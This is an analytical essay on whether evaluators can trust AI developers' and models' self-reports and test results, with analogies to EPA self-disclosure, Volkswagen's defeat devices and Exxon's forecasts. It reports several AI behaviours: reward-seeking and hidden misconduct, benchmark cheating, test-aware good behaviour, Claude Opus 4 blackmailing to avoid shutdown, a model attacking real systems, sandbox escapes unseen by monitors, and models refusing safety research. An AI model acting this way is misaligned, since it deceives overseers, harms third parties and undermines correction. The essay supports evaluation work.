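Apollo Research's framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 rounds of training all involve one kind of task, a habit suited to that task can benefit from every round. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit can benefit from only 100 rounds, while "work out what the grader wants" can still benefit from all 10,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, behaves the same way, and the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over. One reader pointed out that this works only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to others.

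"Do what the user wants" is an equally general strategy, so variety alone can't determine whether a model learns that or learns to please the grader. The grader's mistakes can, because a model that pleases the grader scores higher whenever the grader prefers an answer the user wouldn't want. Where the grader is accurate, the two strategies score the same, and Højmark and colleagues warn that more training with accurate grading won't remove reward-seeking.

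### Rewarding models for confessing

If a model's reports depend on what its grader rewards, a developer might try rewarding honesty about the model's faults. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, an account of whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a coding task can therefore get additional reward for reporting that it cheated, without losing any reward it got for the answer.

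The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it in situations unlike those in its training, including ones that could lead it to invent facts, exploit flaws in a scoring system or scheme against its developer. It often confessed to things its answer had hidden, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. OpenAI reported that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases across the tests.

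That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model misbehaved. A model that misbehaves in 10% of cases and hides 44% of its misconduct would produce a figure of 4.4%, and so would one that misbehaves in 50% of cases and hides about 9%. Someone deciding whether to trust a confession that reports no misconduct needs to know what share of its misconduct the model hides.

Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on honesty being the easiest way to get a high score for a confession. This is plausible when the grader can see what the model did. But suppose the grader detects 70% of violations and accepts a confession only if it matches what the grader found. A model that confesses to one of the other 30% will appear to be making it up and will lose points for telling the truth. The highest-scoring policy is to confess only to what the grader is likely to find.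 So the training could teach the model not to report behaviour the trainers don't know about.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests that models trained to admit known faults may still learn to admit unknown ones. Li, Phuong and Tan trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then gave the models a hidden, harmful objective alongside a user's task, pressured them not to reveal the objective, and questioned them.

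| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden objective by asking (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective recovered | 0% | 28% to 100% |

An F1 score of 1 would mean that the questioning caught every hidden objective and raised no false alarms. The models had only practised admitting factual errors, so the result is good evidence that candour on one subject can carry over to a more serious one.

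This is weaker evidence about habits that a model has picked up in training. The hidden objectives were in the models' instructions, so the models could confess by repeating what they had read. A tendency to give in to pressure isn't written anywhere the model can read it. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model to describe one of its habits brought little consistent improvement in describing others.

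Researchers can count the faults a model failed to confess only if they find those faults some other way, so any published success rate covers only misconduct that somebody detected. To address this, one team could train a bad habit into a model and keep the habit secret from a second team, which then trains the model to confess. If the model then admitted to the habit, that would be much better evidence that an ordinary model's report of no misconduct is informative.

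### When approval favours denial

In most of these experiments, it is obvious which answer would look good, but it is much less obvious when someone asks a model whether it is conscious. A chatbot might exaggerate its inner life to seem interesting, but its developer may prefer that it deny having one, because customers could find claims of suffering disturbing.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* that GPT, Claude and Gemini models nearly always denied having experiences under the control prompts, including prompts that introduced ideas about consciousness. When a prompt directed the same models to attend to their own processing, they reliably described experience in the first person.

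The researchers then altered *features* in Llama 70B, an open model. Features are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany a particular concept, and the researchers chose some associated with deception and role-play. Suppressing these features made claims of experience much more frequent, and amplifying them made the claims much rarer. If the claims were a kind of play-acting, suppressing the features should have made the claims rarer.

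One interpretation is that Llama is performing when it denies having experiences. If training rewarded it for these denials regardless of the truth, they would depend on whatever the model uses to say things it doesn't represent as true, and suppressing that would remove them. On this view, a denial is almost equally likely whether it is true or false, like a model's answer "I would never do that" when asked about forbidden tools.

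However, the features' labels may be misleading. A feature that is active in stories about liars might also be active whenever the model speaks as something other than an ordinary person. Without it, the model might fall back on the way people write about themselves in its training data, and people constantly describe their experiences. The additional claims would then be a case of what Andrews and Birch call gaming. The altered model may also have become more willing to agree with any suggestion in a question. Researchers could check this by asking it about properties it plainly lacks, such as a body temperature.

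Berg and colleagues say that their findings are not direct evidence of consciousness. Their experiment on internal features covers only one model, and it doesn't settle whether Llama's denials or its claims are closer to the truth. But it does show how an evaluator could correct in the wrong direction. An evaluator should discount claims of experience if models exaggerate their inner lives, but should discount denials instead if developers have trained models to make them.

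An evaluator has to know the direction of a bias before correcting for it. Suppose training has shifted how often a model claims some property by 20 percentage points, in an unknown direction. Correcting by 20 points the right way removes the error, but correcting the wrong way doubles it to 40. If both directions are equally likely, the best estimate is the original figure with a wider margin of error.

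An evaluator can measure which way a model's reports about its ordinary behaviour are biased, as was done for models' denials about forbidden tools. Nobody can count experiences, so for reports about those, the evaluator has to ask the developer which answers it rewarded.

### Leniency for companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency has rewarded companies for confessing violations since 1995. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the agency's Audit Policy reduces or waives the civil penalty if a company finds a violation through a documented audit of its own, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days. Like OpenAI's confession training, the policy is meant to make admitting a problem more rewarding than staying silent. However, the company has to fix the problem, whereas the model can keep its reward for cheating.

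Leniency alone doesn't seem to be enough to get facilities to report their own violations. Short and Toffel (2005) found in *Turning Themselves In* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled out their kind of facility for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities, which are more prominent, also disclosed more. Toffel (2008) again connects self-policing with enforcement in *Coerced Confessions*. However, at least one analysis found no sign that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy.

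Inspections might encourage companies to disclose violations by raising their estimate of the chance of being caught. Suppose a company would be fined 100 if an inspector found its violation. The agency will waive the whole fine if the company discloses the violation, but disclosure would still cost it 15 in legal fees and unwelcome attention. If the company thinks the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine for staying quiet is 10, so it stays quiet. If a recent inspection raises its estimate to 30%, the expected fine is 30, so it discloses.

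Short and Toffel also compared two legal protections that some states offer. They found some evidence that immunity from penalties for disclosed violations encouraged companies to disclose, but none that audit privilege, which lets a company keep its audit documents out of legal proceedings, did so. That fits the idea that companies weigh the consequences of disclosing, since privilege does little to protect a company that admits a violation and may make it easier to stay silent.

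In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied whether voluntary disclosure is a sign that a company is policing itself effectively. According to a summary in the management magazine strategy+business, self-policing can improve performance at companies with good compliance records but is unlikely to help those with a history of violations. In the version published in 2011, Toffel and Short report that companies that came forward improved on average, and that regulators moved inspections away from them.

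Part of that improvement could come from the lighter inspection, because inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often. Toffel and Short also found better environmental performance, which is harder to explain by fewer visits. But companies choose whether to disclose, and a company that confesses just after hiring a more careful manager would probably have improved anyway. This matters a great deal to a lawmaker who hopes leniency will make companies better, and less to an inspector who only wants to know which companies to visit.

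Companies might also disclose only what does them little harm to admit. Pfaff and Sanchirico argued in 2004 that companies didn't report significant violations under the Audit Policy because its terms were unfavorable to them. If so, a company could report a missing form, earn a reputation for openness, and then face fewer inspections that might find a leaking tank.

### The case against discounting everything

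If evaluators respond to this evidence of exaggeration by ignoring whatever companies say about themselves, they remove the companies' reason to be candid. A company may admit a fault, despite the harm to itself, because it expects people to believe more of its other statements as a result. If evaluators give the same low weight to every statement from every company, the candid company gains no credibility from its admission. It stops making admissions, and evaluators lose some of the most informative reports they had.

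AI companies may already face something similar. OpenAI's frankness about its monitoring helped its critics in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

Experience with the Audit Policy supports only part of the objection. Companies did need something in return for disclosing, but the agency offered lower penalties, which didn't require it to believe their reassurances. Disclosure also seems to have depended on fear of discovery. An evaluator can therefore give almost no weight to "our safeguards are adequate" without losing many admissions, as long as admissions still earn leniency and someone keeps looking for what companies haven't admitted. OpenAI's confession training similarly rewards the model for an honest confession without scoring the preceding answer any higher.

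The objection applies more strongly to a discount that ignores a company's record. Disclosure was a better sign of effective self-policing at companies with good compliance histories than at those with poor ones. An evaluator who treated both alike would trust the first group too little or the second too much. AI companies have short histories, and a developer with no recorded violations may have had few inspections. Its clean record should therefore count for less than that of a factory that inspectors have visited for twenty years.

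If a company can always escape a penalty by confessing, it may spend less on preventing violations and rely on reporting them afterwards. The Audit Policy limits this by requiring companies to correct violations within 60 days, but a developer whose model has broken into another company's computers can't undo the intrusion.

A regulator of AI companies could limit the credit it gives for self-reporting. It could reduce the fine for a developer that reports a model's escape from a test environment before anyone else discovers it, but still make the developer pay for the damage. It could also keep inspecting the developer's other tests as often as before, because an honest report about one escape is weak evidence about whether there were others.

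## Behaviour on tests that the subject can recognise

A company's or model's behaviour is usually better evidence than what it says about itself, but only if a badly behaved one would also behave badly while an evaluator is watching. If it knows when it is being watched and which behaviour counts, it can behave well just for that period, and its good behaviour is then about as informative as a promise.

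### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Carmakers can't sell a model in the United States until it passes a laboratory emissions test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. The fixed sequence makes the results comparable, but it also lets carmakers know exactly what the test will look like.

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It kept the emission controls fully working during a test and made them less effective on the road.

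The researchers who exposed this had hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet the strict American limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drive them through cities, along motorways and up hills. The engineers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed mostly within the limit, so the equipment wasn't at fault. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory.

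Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted far too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The EPA said the cars' emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

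A laboratory pass had a likelihood ratio of about one for these cars, because the software produced it however much they polluted on the road. Regulators also couldn't have corrected the laboratory results with a single factor, because road emissions from just two cars that passed ranged from 5 to 35 times the limit.

### Air monitors that run every sixth day

Many American air-pollution monitors used to measure fine particles only once every six days, on dates that the EPA published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that pollution was about 1.6% lower on the monitored ones. Weekly patterns can't explain the difference, because monitoring every six days falls equally often on each day of the week.

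The gap was larger when high pollution put an area in danger of breaking the federal standard. On monitored days, cities also issued more air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less. This suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions, although each warning was legal.

If air is 1.6% cleaner on one day in six and the monitor runs only on that day, the official pollution average is about 1.3% too low. An error of that size would hardly matter for most areas, but it might for one that only just meets the standard.

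Volkswagen and the cities both knew when the test was, but an evaluator should discount Volkswagen's results far more than the cities'. A carmaker writes the software once and can then switch between two kinds of behaviour with no further effort, whereas a city has to persuade thousands of drivers and factory managers to cut back for a day, and most of them won't. So an evaluator who learns that a subject can recognise a test also has to ask how easily it can change its behaviour. A language model can do so effortlessly, which makes it more like the car, but that doesn't mean every model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

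### Developers' scores on known benchmarks

AI developers usually know what is in the tests that customers care about. Unlike Volkswagen with its official test, they also choose which results to publish.

Chatbot Arena, the most closely watched chatbot ranking in 2025, is based on visitors' votes for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions there and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

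Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Suppose, for illustration, that luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 identical versions will then score about 20 points too high on average. The Arena's operators replied that other developers were free to submit more versions too. This answers the complaint that the practice is unfair to competitors, but it doesn't help a customer who sees only the winning score.

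Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and entered it in the Arena, where it ranked second. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd when the Arena tested it, so a company can get a misleading ranking without falsifying any numbers.

Independent re-runs of a developer's own tests can reveal a similar gap. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Both figures may have been correct, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a slightly different set of problems. But customers could only buy the model that scored about 10%. It therefore helps evaluators to know whether the model, settings and amount of computing behind a developer's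 score match what customers will get.

A developer can also prepare a model for a known benchmark, either on purpose or by training it on web pages that happen to contain the questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in 2024 by writing more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to about 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. So the right discount varied between developers, and readers could not tell from the public scores which developers' results needed it.

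More capable models can also cheat without the developer's help. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 looked online for the answers to the BrowseComp benchmark and tried to decrypt the test data instead of solving the problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. AISI treats its count of such attempts as a minimum because the program that looks for them may miss some. A developer could report a score honestly and still mislead people if the model got the score by cheating.

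### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that somebody is probably testing it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares it to a problem in psychology, where people behave differently because they know they are in a study. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or appear safer than it is.

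Researchers can check whether a model can recognise a test by showing it a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use, or by showing it one of each and asking which is the test. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and the best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered the possibility while it was working.

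To study whether a model recognises tests, researchers read what it writes, including its chain of thought, and count unprompted remarks that it may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used both methods on models from 2025 and found no such remarks from GPT-5. But they couldn't see GPT-5's chain of thought, and the model writes little when it uses tools, so the absence of remarks is very weak evidence that it didn't recognise the tests.

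Awareness of a test is harder to detect when the model doesn't state it, because there is no sentence to search for. Anthropic looks for signs of unstated awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to something the model chose to do. These scores are harder to check than a written remark, because checking them requires access to the model and some confidence that the tools interpret its activity correctly.

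Models can also do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. According to a report on AISI's research by the Chinese news site Ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Noticing that a task looks like a test presumably takes less thought than solving the 40-minute problems.

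Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion, describes the model's evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

| What the researchers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated awareness in behavioural audits | Models before Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1–3% |
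| Stated awareness in behavioural audits | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10–15% |
| Mentions of a possible test in AISI's sabotage scenarios, with reasoning on | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% |
| Mentions of a possible test in AISI's sabotage scenarios, with reasoning on | Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 17% |
| Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
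| Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from different tests, so only rows with the same description are comparable. Sonnet 4.5 appears twice with quite different rates, which shows that the rate depends heavily on the scenario. The rate also doesn't rise with every new model.

The highest figure comes from AISI's research for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model reliably does what it should. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. According to the security news site Help Net Security, the company said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

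A model that mentions a possible test may not believe it is in one. Souly and colleagues note that models often mention the possibility, carry on with the task and later reason confidently as if the situation were real. Still, suspicion of a test could greatly weaken the evidence from good behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 500 test runs. Normally this would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of misbehaviour above 0.6%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and that suspicion always made it behave, only the other 20 runs would be informative, and they would rule out only rates above 14%.

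That is the worst case. In the best case, the suspicion has no effect and all 500 runs count. Anthropic trains for the best case and, in its constitution for Claude, asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema complains that the company measures how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but offers little or no estimate of how much that awareness changes its behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell where the true figure falls between 0.6% and 14%.

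### AISI's attempt at a realistic test

AISI's case study, published in April 2026, is one of the more careful attempts to build a test that a model would mistake for ordinary work. Souly and colleagues tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

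AISI's researchers started from Petri, an open-source tool in which a second language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool use. Without further guidance, the second model often invents suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. So the researchers studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works and gave the tested model a close imitation of that assistant's instructions and tools.

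They then checked whether the imitation was convincing. They took records of AISI's own staff using Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in the simulation. The three Claude models read one real transcript and one simulated transcript and had to say which was the test.

Most models did worse than chance, which was 50%. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. In a separate comparison between the two simulations, Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri as the more test-like 74% of the time.

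The sabotage scenarios used the same realistic surroundings, but all three models could still tell them from AISI's real records when asked, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive and important. Unlike a routine bug fix, a request to make a model less inclined to preserve itself looks like something a safety researcher made up.

Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because the situations that worry evaluators most are those where nobody uses the models yet. They add that it would matter less if test tasks matched those in real use. A model's behaviour in a test is still a fair guide if it suspects a test whenever the stakes are high, because it will suspect one in a real emergency too. The damage comes from models that suspect a test only when they are being tested.

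None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. A grader model flagged a few cases, but those that people reviewed were all false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example because they thought a model should be able to report wrongdoing. AISI's staff also saw such refusals outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 once refused to help format descriptions of the scenarios for the case study because it didn't want to assist with research involving deception. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that the models weren't refusing in order to impress the evaluator.

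The absence of sabotage deserves less credit because the models could recognise the scenarios, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it. AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 and again saw no spontaneous sabotage, but said it couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had affected their behaviour. Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage. This result is harder to dismiss, because a model trying to impress an evaluator would be unlikely to do that.

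The test's design could also make awareness harder to see. When a model remarks that it seems to be in a test, Petri's second model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. The tested model may then believe the conversation is real, or it may still suspect a test but not mention it. Souly and colleagues expect the second effect to be small for the models they tested, because the second model doesn't push very hard. But a developer that repeatedly adjusted a test, or a model, until the remarks disappeared would be gaming its own measure of awareness.

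Sometimes an evaluator's best response is to give no verdict. Apollo Research had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no serious misalignment in preliminary testing. However, the model said so often that it suspected it was being tested that Apollo didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic published this reservation even though it could have advertised the clean result.

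### Whether awareness changes what models do

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test.

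If a model like this recognised nine out of ten tests, evaluators would observe blackmail in about 11% of runs, a fifth of the rate when it believed the situation was real. But the researchers didn't control whether the model concluded that it was being tested. Another difference between runs, such as how closely the model had read the emails, could have affected both its conclusion and its behaviour.

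Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's awareness of the test directly. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. This changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests, so awareness can affect behaviour. The size and even the direction of the effect varied between models, so evaluators can't apply one model's correction to another. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this kind of work, or they may soon be unable to verify a developer's claims about loss of control.

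A security incident in July 2026 shows a different relationship between a model's suspicion that it is being tested and its behaviour. During an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project belonging to real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

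AISI found that telling the model its target was real didn't lower the rate of attacks. The model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. Its belief that nobody real was involved therefore seems to have been more of an excuse for the attacks than their cause. If the model had behaved worse only because it suspected a test, as a person might shoot freely in a video game, it should have stopped once it learned that the target was real.

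Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected it was in a simulation. This is sensible for the same reason that an admission against interest is credible. An evaluator can fail a model for misbehaving on a test it recognised, but shouldn't pass it because it behaved well on one. Suppose that 30% of unsafe models would misbehave on such a test, compared with 2% of safe ones (both figures are invented). Misbehaviour is then 15 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, while good behaviour is only 1.4 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

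Newer models did better in AISI's version of the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Anthropic would benefit if people credited the training. The two explanations can be tested, because if training is responsible, the newer models should also behave well in runs where neither their words nor their internal activity suggests that they suspect a test.

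### Surprise checks, continuous monitoring and records

A surprise check works because the subject doesn't know when it will happen. If the air monitors had run on random days, a city would have had to keep pollution down all year to get the benefit it got from about 61 days of effort. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under ordinary driving conditions, and the European Union added an on-road test to its approval process.

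A language model is harder to surprise with a test than a factory manager is. The manager knows that most days pass without an inspection, but a model starts each conversation afresh and may have little to judge by except its contents. If those contents are obviously artificial, the model can recognise the test even when it is unannounced. A convincing test may also become less useful once researchers publish it, since later models can learn from the description. Evaluators therefore have to keep making new tests and withhold some of them, which makes their work harder for outsiders to check.

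The tested model should also have no part in building the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that developers used both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems for evaluating those same models. There is no sign that either model took advantage of this, but it is still odd to have a model work on a test when it may benefit from the result.

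Continuous monitoring doesn't need to be a surprise, because a subject that is always watched has no chance to behave differently unobserved. Unlike a test before release, monitoring an AI system can also trigger an automatic safeguard or bring in a person, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that this can prevent harm.

But a monitor only helps if it detects what matters. China's power plants had monitors running in their chimneys around the clock, but in some regions the reported improvement didn't appear in the satellite data. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its chain of thought or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

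In one of AISI's experiments, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, as Ifeng reports. Its undetected escapes work out at about 16% of all runs. Anthropic had switched off the model's safeguards for the test, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, a clean record from a monitor like this one is weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

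Agents can also behave differently when they know they are being monitored. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them about the monitor. If an evaluator relies on that reasoning, continuous monitoring has some of the same weakness as a scheduled test, because the subject knows it is being observed.

In records of real use, the model had no test to recognise. These records can show how often a model gives in to pressure or exceeds its instructions across millions of ordinary tasks, and evaluators can search them again when they think of a new question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million stored transcripts, which Anthropic carried out after its models broke into outside companies' systems. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude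 reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the fourth because Anthropic hadn't realised that another set of transcripts also involved internet access. Another limitation is that a Claude model was judging the conduct of other Claude models.

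Although these transcripts came largely from tests and training, the models were attacking real systems because of a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the situation is real would have been dangerous here, so developers have good reason to want consistent behaviour and not just accurate recognition of tests.

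Any harm that records show has already happened, and they contain few examples of the rare, high-stakes situations that evaluators most want to know about. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats auditing before release, monitoring during use and investigating afterwards as parts of the same job, and the weaknesses described here are a reason to do all three. A realistic test can cover a situation that has never occurred, and records can show whether the model's everyday behaviour in the test matches its behaviour in use. If a model refuses 5% of ordinary requests in both, the test probably reflects how the model really behaves. If it refuses 5% in the test but 1% in use, its good conduct in the high-stakes scenarios deserves a much larger discount.

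Outsiders can rarely make that comparison because the developer holds the records, decides how long to keep them and chooses what to release. If the developer says it searched the records and found nothing, that is another self-report.

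## Evidence from inside: documents, insiders and model internals

If evaluators could read a developer's internal records, they wouldn't need the developer's summary of them. People write most of these records to get work done, and someone briefing a manager on a technical problem has little reason to reassure the public, though they may still want the manager's approval. The records become less reliable as evidence once their writers expect outsiders to read them.

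### Exxon's climate forecasts

In 2015, journalists uncovered memos showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 papers by the company's scientists for temperature forecasts. They found 16, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed.

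They did this in two ways, using the warming per decade and the warming relative to the heating effect of greenhouse gases. They included the second measure because a forecaster can understand the climate well and still guess future emissions wrongly. Since some documents contain several scenarios, they also counted each graph or table once.

| Measure | Forecasts consistent with later temperatures | Graphs and tables consistent with later temperatures |
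|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming relative to greenhouse heating | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

A forecast with a wide margin of error passes this test more easily, and nine of the 12 graphs and tables had a stated margin. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those from assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than that assumption scores zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67% on both measures. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the first measure.

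In 2000, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the world lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own scientists had been making such predictions for about two decades.

In judging Raymond's statement, the fact that the company had the forecasts matters more than their accuracy. Internal documents can show whether a company knew its report was wrong, while satellite data can usually show only that it was wrong. In 1982, Exxon's research arm circulated a briefing widely among managers, marked as proprietary, with a graph of expected warming. After that, the company could hardly plead ignorance, although an individual executive 18 years later might have. The forecasts' accuracy also weakens the possible excuse that the scientists' models were too crude for managers to take seriously.

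In Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*, Exxon spokesperson Todd Spitler said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, and that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. He has a point about secrecy, because only seven of the 12 documents containing forecasts were internal memos, all from 1985 or earlier, and the other five were published papers. But the published papers make Raymond's statement harder to defend, because he was contradicting his own company's published research.

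The audience seems to have mattered more than secrecy. Scientists writing for a journal had to satisfy other scientists, while executives addressed shareholders and the public. Ed Garvey, who worked on climate research at Exxon in the late 1970s, recalls that the company didn't try to steer his team's findings. He calls the contrast between that work and the company's later advertising "two-headedness".

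Two of the three researchers have also given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and a law firm that represents some of the plaintiffs paid Oreskes for 3.5 hours of consulting in 2017. These ties call for only a small discount, since anyone can compare the published graphs with temperature records. The choice of documents is a bigger worry. If one memo in 500 is alarming, a company with 10,000 memos has 20 alarming ones for a critic to quote. Supran and colleagues reduce this problem by using every forecast they could find, but they could search only files that Exxon, journalists and campaigners had made public.

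A gap between internal knowledge and public statements doesn't automatically make a company liable. Exxon won a case in New York that accused it of misleading people over climate change, according to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. An evaluator deciding whether to believe the company next time can look beyond the particular statements and law that a court considers.

Lawsuits can also make internal records public, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other. California's case against OpenAI may eventually reveal internal records about AI safety, as journalists revealed Exxon's forecasts. Emails from the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, could show whether anyone had warned that the test environment was insecure.

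### Testimony from AI company staff

Employees can describe things that nobody wrote down. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

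Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate is a personal judgement, and Anthropic has long presented itself as taking such dangers seriously, so an evaluator can learn little from it about how the company behaves. The admission about the plan is stronger evidence because Hubinger is responsible for alignment work and made his employer look worse two months before the company sold shares to the public.

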